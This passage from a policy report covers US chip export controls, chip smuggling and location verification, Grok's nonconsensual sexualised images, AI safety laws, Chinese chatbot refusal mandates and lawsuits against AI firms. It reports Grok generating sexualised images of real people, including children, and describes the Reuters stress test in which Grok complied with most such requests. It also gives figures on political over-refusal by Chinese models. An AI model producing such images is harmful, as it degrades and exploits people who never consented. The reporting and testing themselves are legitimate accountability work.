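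Some of those buyers proposed changes to the conditions. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent him a draft in early 2026. Teter said he shared it with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and passed their proposed changes on to American officials. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but in this case the customers whose access the rule was supposed to limit were also consulted. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee has backed tighter controls and chose which parts of the testimony to publish, so it may have left out testimony favorable to Nvidia.

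Three people told The Information that Kessler also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that other agencies sometimes objected.

### Licences without many sales

Loosening the rule did not bring back Nvidia's Chinese market. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied for (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). Almost 580,000 were Nvidia's (Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire, *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026). But government records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

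Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, but it had stopped shipping them by mid-November (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, about a sixth of the number approved for Nvidia. Those sales were about 2% of the $108 billion in total revenue that Nvidia had forecast for the quarter.

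China's own government was part of the reason. Within days of Trump's December announcement, his AI adviser, David Sacks, said that China was "rejecting" the H200, as Roy (2026) recalls in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. After four changes in American policy in about three years, a Chinese company had good reason to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. American reversals may therefore have pushed Chinese buyers towards Huawei as much as the controls themselves did, though the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

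### Why this mandate was easy to loosen

The chip export rule changed more often than most of the voluntary safeguards described earlier, even though a mandate is supposed to be harder to drop than a company's promise. The presumption against selling China any chip that scored above 4,800 lasted a little over three years, from October 2022 to January 2026, while DJI kept its voluntary block for a decade.

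Export controls can change quickly partly because the law lets BIS amend them without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments. In 2023 the bureau defended short notice by arguing that delaying the original rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. That is a good reason to tighten controls quickly, but the government can use the same power to loosen them just as quickly. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day BIS published it. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May of that year that it would drop the requirement.

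The fee also gave the government a reason to allow more sales. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, which is small compared with the federal budget. But an agency that restricts a product for security reasons should probably not also earn money from each sale.

A company will design a product to fit a limit it expects to last, but the limit on Nvidia's chips changes often. If Nvidia expects the limit to change with the next White House meeting, it may do better to spend its effort on lobbying. Nvidia also lost billions of dollars on the H20, even though the chip met every published limit.

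### How many chips China gets illegally

Some Chinese buyers get the restricted chips anyway. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records.

Criminal cases give firmer figures for individual schemes. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, prosecutors unsealed a case involving $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report. If the charge is correct, that one scheme was about as large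 as Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter before it stopped shipping. (The comparison is rough, since a server costs more than the chips inside it.)

Sellers don't always know where their chips have gone. Teter told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that in 2025 he might not have seen it as a sign of smuggling if the location of up to 50 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips couldn't be confirmed. In October 2025 he had Nvidia stop selling to Megaspeed, a customer under investigation, but he said Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia.

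### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a seller or a government check whether a chip is where its buyer said it would be. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends straight back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. A server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply over fibre from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

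The method can still fail. If someone extracts the chip's secret key, a device in Singapore can respond in the chip's place. A chip that never connects to the internet won't respond, which is suspicious but doesn't reveal where it is. Checking location also doesn't stop a Chinese company from legally renting a chip in Malaysia and using it from Beijing.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that helps data centres monitor their chips and can estimate where the chips are. Customers choose whether to install it, so it can help an honest company keep track of its equipment, but a smuggler will leave it out.

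Nvidia has objected much more strongly to kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and to back doors, which would give someone hidden access. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspicions that the H20 contained such features. Nvidia's chief security officer replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (Reber, 2025) that the company's chips had none and should never have any, because hackers could find and exploit them.

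That is a good argument against a kill switch, since a stolen code could shut down a hospital's computers. It is weaker against location verification, which reports where a chip is but leaves it running. Drone safeguards differ in a similar way: no-fly zones block flight, while Remote ID only broadcasts a drone's identity and location. However, Nvidia also has to persuade Chinese customers, who may suspect that a chip built to report to an American company does more than that, and who can now buy from Huawei instead.

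### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would make some form of checking compulsory. Lawmakers want to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that the text of the defence bill was due within days.

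The House committee approved its version of the Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced chip that leaves the country. The mechanism would have to show, as far as practicable, whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. Companies would have to report chips that fail the check, including tampered chips.

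The Act would let the Commerce Department choose between location signals and periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, argues that inspections should be random because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. That is a sensible criticism, and nuclear inspectors already make some visits at short notice.

Lawmakers have also weakened the bill since 2025. The first deadline has moved from 180 days to a year. The department would have up to two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, so they might not arrive until four years after the Act became law. The original bill would have made the department require any mechanisms it found appropriate, but the March text only allows it to.

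Nvidia seems to think it can comply with the bill, although its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. Three companies that support the bill argue that reliable checks would speed up export approvals and increase sales, but they develop location technology and would profit from the law.

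Even if the Act passes, its effect will depend largely on officials in the department that has repeatedly changed the export rules. The March text would let them choose signed statements or announced inspections over location signals. The administration has shown little interest in going further. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no more restrictions on Nvidia's older chips were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

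Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would leave officials less discretion by banning the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A president who wanted to allow those sales sooner would have to persuade Congress to change the law, whereas allowing H200 sales took only an announcement and a new rule from BIS.

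## AI laws: bans, disclosure duties and enforceable promises

AI laws cover things that are harder to measure than whether a chip is below a legal limit, such as what a model will produce for a persistent user and whether a company follows its own safety policy. Some of these laws ban particular outputs, and others require developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. Older laws on consumer protection and negligence also apply, and lawsuits under them have sometimes led companies to change their products before the new laws took effect.

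### Grok's sexualised images

xAI had always marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals. In late December 2025 it launched an image editor inside X, Elon Musk's social network. A stranger could turn a photograph from someone's post into a sexualised image and circulate it on the same network (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

The research group AI Forensics found that 53% of the images in posts mentioning Grok from the week around New Year showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, including about 23,000 of children. Almost 30% of the images of children that the group found were still on X a week or more after someone flagged them, according to The Record's *State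 AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

xAI had left out safeguards that its rivals had built. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the company's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily imply someone under age, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports for the Associated Press. Internal documents cited by Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

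The Record reports that Grok's user numbers jumped in December as people discovered the feature. This is the best evidence among the AI cases that a company can win users by leaving out a safeguard. But many of the new users may have paid nothing or soon left.

xAI restricted the tool in steps. Early in January it limited image generation and editing on X to paying users. Virginia's lawyers say this "simply made that generation profitable". A payment card makes a user easier to trace, but it doesn't prevent the image.

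In mid-January, X said it had blocked Grok's public account from making such images. It also promised to stop Grok from undressing real people in places where that is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). The second limit is a clear sign of the law's influence, because it applies only where the practice is illegal.

Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, called X's measures "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters then tested the limits by giving Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often added that the person had not consented.

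Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In a second round on 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%). With samples this small, the fall could be chance. X had stopped Grok's public account from producing the flood of images, but the chatbot still made them for users who asked in private.

The reporters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time, even though the EU had not yet banned nudification tools. The three companies' voluntary safeguards therefore worked better than a month of government pressure on the fourth company.

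### What regulators and courts did about Grok

The table lists some of the main official actions.

| Authority | Action in 2026 | What the companies could lose | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's government | Blocked Grok in January | Access to the market | Lifted the block after X announced new limits |
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | No finding |
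| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X on 26 January | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | No decision |
| Amsterdam District Court | Ruled against xAI and X on 26 March | €100,000 a day, up to €10 million per company | A ban on undressing people who live in the Netherlands |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued on 23 November | In Virginia, $2,500 per wilful violation, plus profits | Undecided |

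The Dutch case, brought by Offlimits, a group that fights online sexual abuse, produced the most specific order. X and Grok said they had taken measures against nonconsensual deepfake nudes, but Offlimits had used Grok to make a video of an undressed person shortly before the hearing, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*. The judge required the companies to explain in writing how they had complied, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

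Offlimits (2026) argues that the order in effect applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. To be sure of complying, a company would have to block such edits everywhere or start checking. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) notes that fines are capped at €10 million for each company. Each would reach the cap after 100 days, and further days would add nothing unless the court raised it. The judge also barred xAI from offering Grok on X while in breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). Losing X, its main channel to users, would probably hurt xAI more than the fines.

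It is unclear how well xAI's limits have worked since then. In June an investigation found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026), though hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones. That month Canada's privacy regulator found that Grok had broken the law (Mullick, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*, 2026). In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok making such images of her (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

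Virginia and Oregon alleged in November that Grok could still produce the images. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly whenever "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Repeating Reuters' test with the same prompts would be more informative than either side's statements.

Ofcom's investigation of X shows how a law can miss part of a product. Ofcom could examine images shared on X but not the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act did not cover images generated that way, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. By October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had made no finding and had narrowed the case to illegal content, as its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) records. The one repair it had obtained was for a fault that let some unverified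 accounts see pornography behind age gates. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom reported it, but the fault was separate from the Grok complaints and presumably easy to fix.

### Europe's ban on nudification tools

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to ban AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The ban also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The new provisions, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), forbid anyone to sell, put into service or use these systems.

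The EU ban on AI nudification apps in effect requires providers of general image tools to build safeguards. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, they may not put such a tool on the EU market without adequate technical protections, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The maximum fine is €35 million, or 7% of worldwide turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

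The ban may not cover everything Grok did. Reuters reporters asked it to show people in bikinis and degrading poses, not full nudity or sex acts, and an edited picture of someone in a bikini does not obviously show "intimate parts". The Commission's guidelines could clarify this, but they are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

On the afternoon the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million from the EU. One day is too short to judge a ban, but a large fine does little to deter site owners whom the authorities can't find or make pay.

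The European Commission has therefore also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, through which people reach these tools, what they were doing to keep the apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. These companies have offices and assets in Europe, so they have more reason to respond.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only better enforcement of its existing rules. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, yet none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. That is a good argument for better enforcement in X's case, but it is less convincing for small nudification sites, because the duty applies only to very large platforms and search engines.

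### Duties to publish a safety framework and follow it

California, New York and the EU now each legally require frontier safety frameworks. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The law also forbids materially false statements about those risks and protects employees who report dangers.

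New York's RAISE Act follows much the same design. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes after technology companies objected, and the final law omits that ban and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

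Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

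| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| May a company weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must still reduce systemic risks as the Act requires, and the regulator sees the new text |
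| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under California's SB 53, a company can legally lower its own standard if it publicly explains the change. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The law did not make that promise enforceable, because Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary. This separation, which OpenAI also uses, lets a company decide which of its promises a court can enforce.

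The American fines are also too small to affect a decision about an important model. If delaying a release by a week cost a developer $10 million (an invented figure), paying a $1 million fine would be cheaper than waiting, even if California were certain to detect the violation. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to 3% of that, or €300 million, which might well change the decision.

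In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because SB 53 holds companies to frameworks they write themselves, they can benefit from vague wording.

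Most of the frameworks predate these laws. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already done so. The laws added the incident reports, the protection for employees and the penalties for lying. The EU's code may also have influenced one framework's content. It requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind added that risk to its framework two months after the code came out. Google presented the change as a product of its own research, and both explanations may be true.

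The American laws could also disappear. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a developer that expects Congress or a judge to block it has less reason to spend money on complying.

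### What Chinese models must refuse

China's rules of August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Developers must prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or promotes separatism, along with violence, obscenity and false information. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

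A Chinese technical standard makes the duty measurable. The developer prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse every question that mentions politics. The Western laws described above set no limit on over-refusal.

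Models from Chinese developers refuse more political questions than American ones. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to several models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between answers in Chinese and in English, which suggests that much of the difference between the models comes from developers' deliberate choices rather than from training on a censored internet.

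This is some of the strongest evidence that a mandate can change what AI models refuse. The Chinese government can test for the behaviour it wants, and a company that fails loses access to its home market. However, the rules protect the government from criticism as well as the public from harm, so their success doesn't justify what the models refuse. The rules also have limited reach when a developer releases its model for anyone to download. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer the censored questions.

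### Lawsuits over harm and broken promises

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new protections for minors the same day. A year later, after more lawsuits, an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission and a new California law, it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. Any of these, or the bad publicity, could have prompted the decision. The company settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026.

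OpenAI also responded quickly to a similar case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued on 26 August 2025. OpenAI announced parental controls within days and released them on 29 September. It had already been working on protections for users in distress, so the lawsuit may have affected the timing of its plans more than their content.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI. Both companies had made many of their own changes before the law took effect, so for them it mainly makes it harder to reverse protections they adopted under the threat of lawsuits. Smaller companies that nobody had sued may have had to add more protections.

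Consumer-protection law can turn a voluntary promise into an enforceable one. Virginia argues that Musk's companies misrepresented the safeguards they had put in place. A company can avoid such a claim by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. Oregon goes further, according to Popular AI, and argues that the companies broke its trade-practices law simply by releasing Grok without good enough protections. If the court accepts that argument, a company could be liable even if it had said nothing about safety.

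On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

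That case is much harder to win than one about a child who has died, because the judge would have to decide how likely a future catastrophe is and then stop some of the world's largest companies from developing their main product. The suit may still influence what executives say, since they now know that a frank warning can become evidence against them.

### Duties that governments postponed

Governments also retreat from mandates under pressure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into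 products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. But in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had also asked the Commission for a two-year pause, and the Trump administration was criticising European technology rules as a burden on American firms. The late standards would have justified some delay even without this pressure, so we can't tell how much of the 16 months resulted from it.

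The postponement also put companies that had spent money to meet the August deadline at a disadvantage, because rivals that had waited got another 16 months to comply. If companies learn that deadlines move when enough of them are unready, the sensible choice before the next deadline is to wait and lobby.

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned nudification tools, and the ban began to apply about four months later. Many people had seen Grok's images and could name some of the victims, whereas people wrongly rejected by a hiring system usually never find out.
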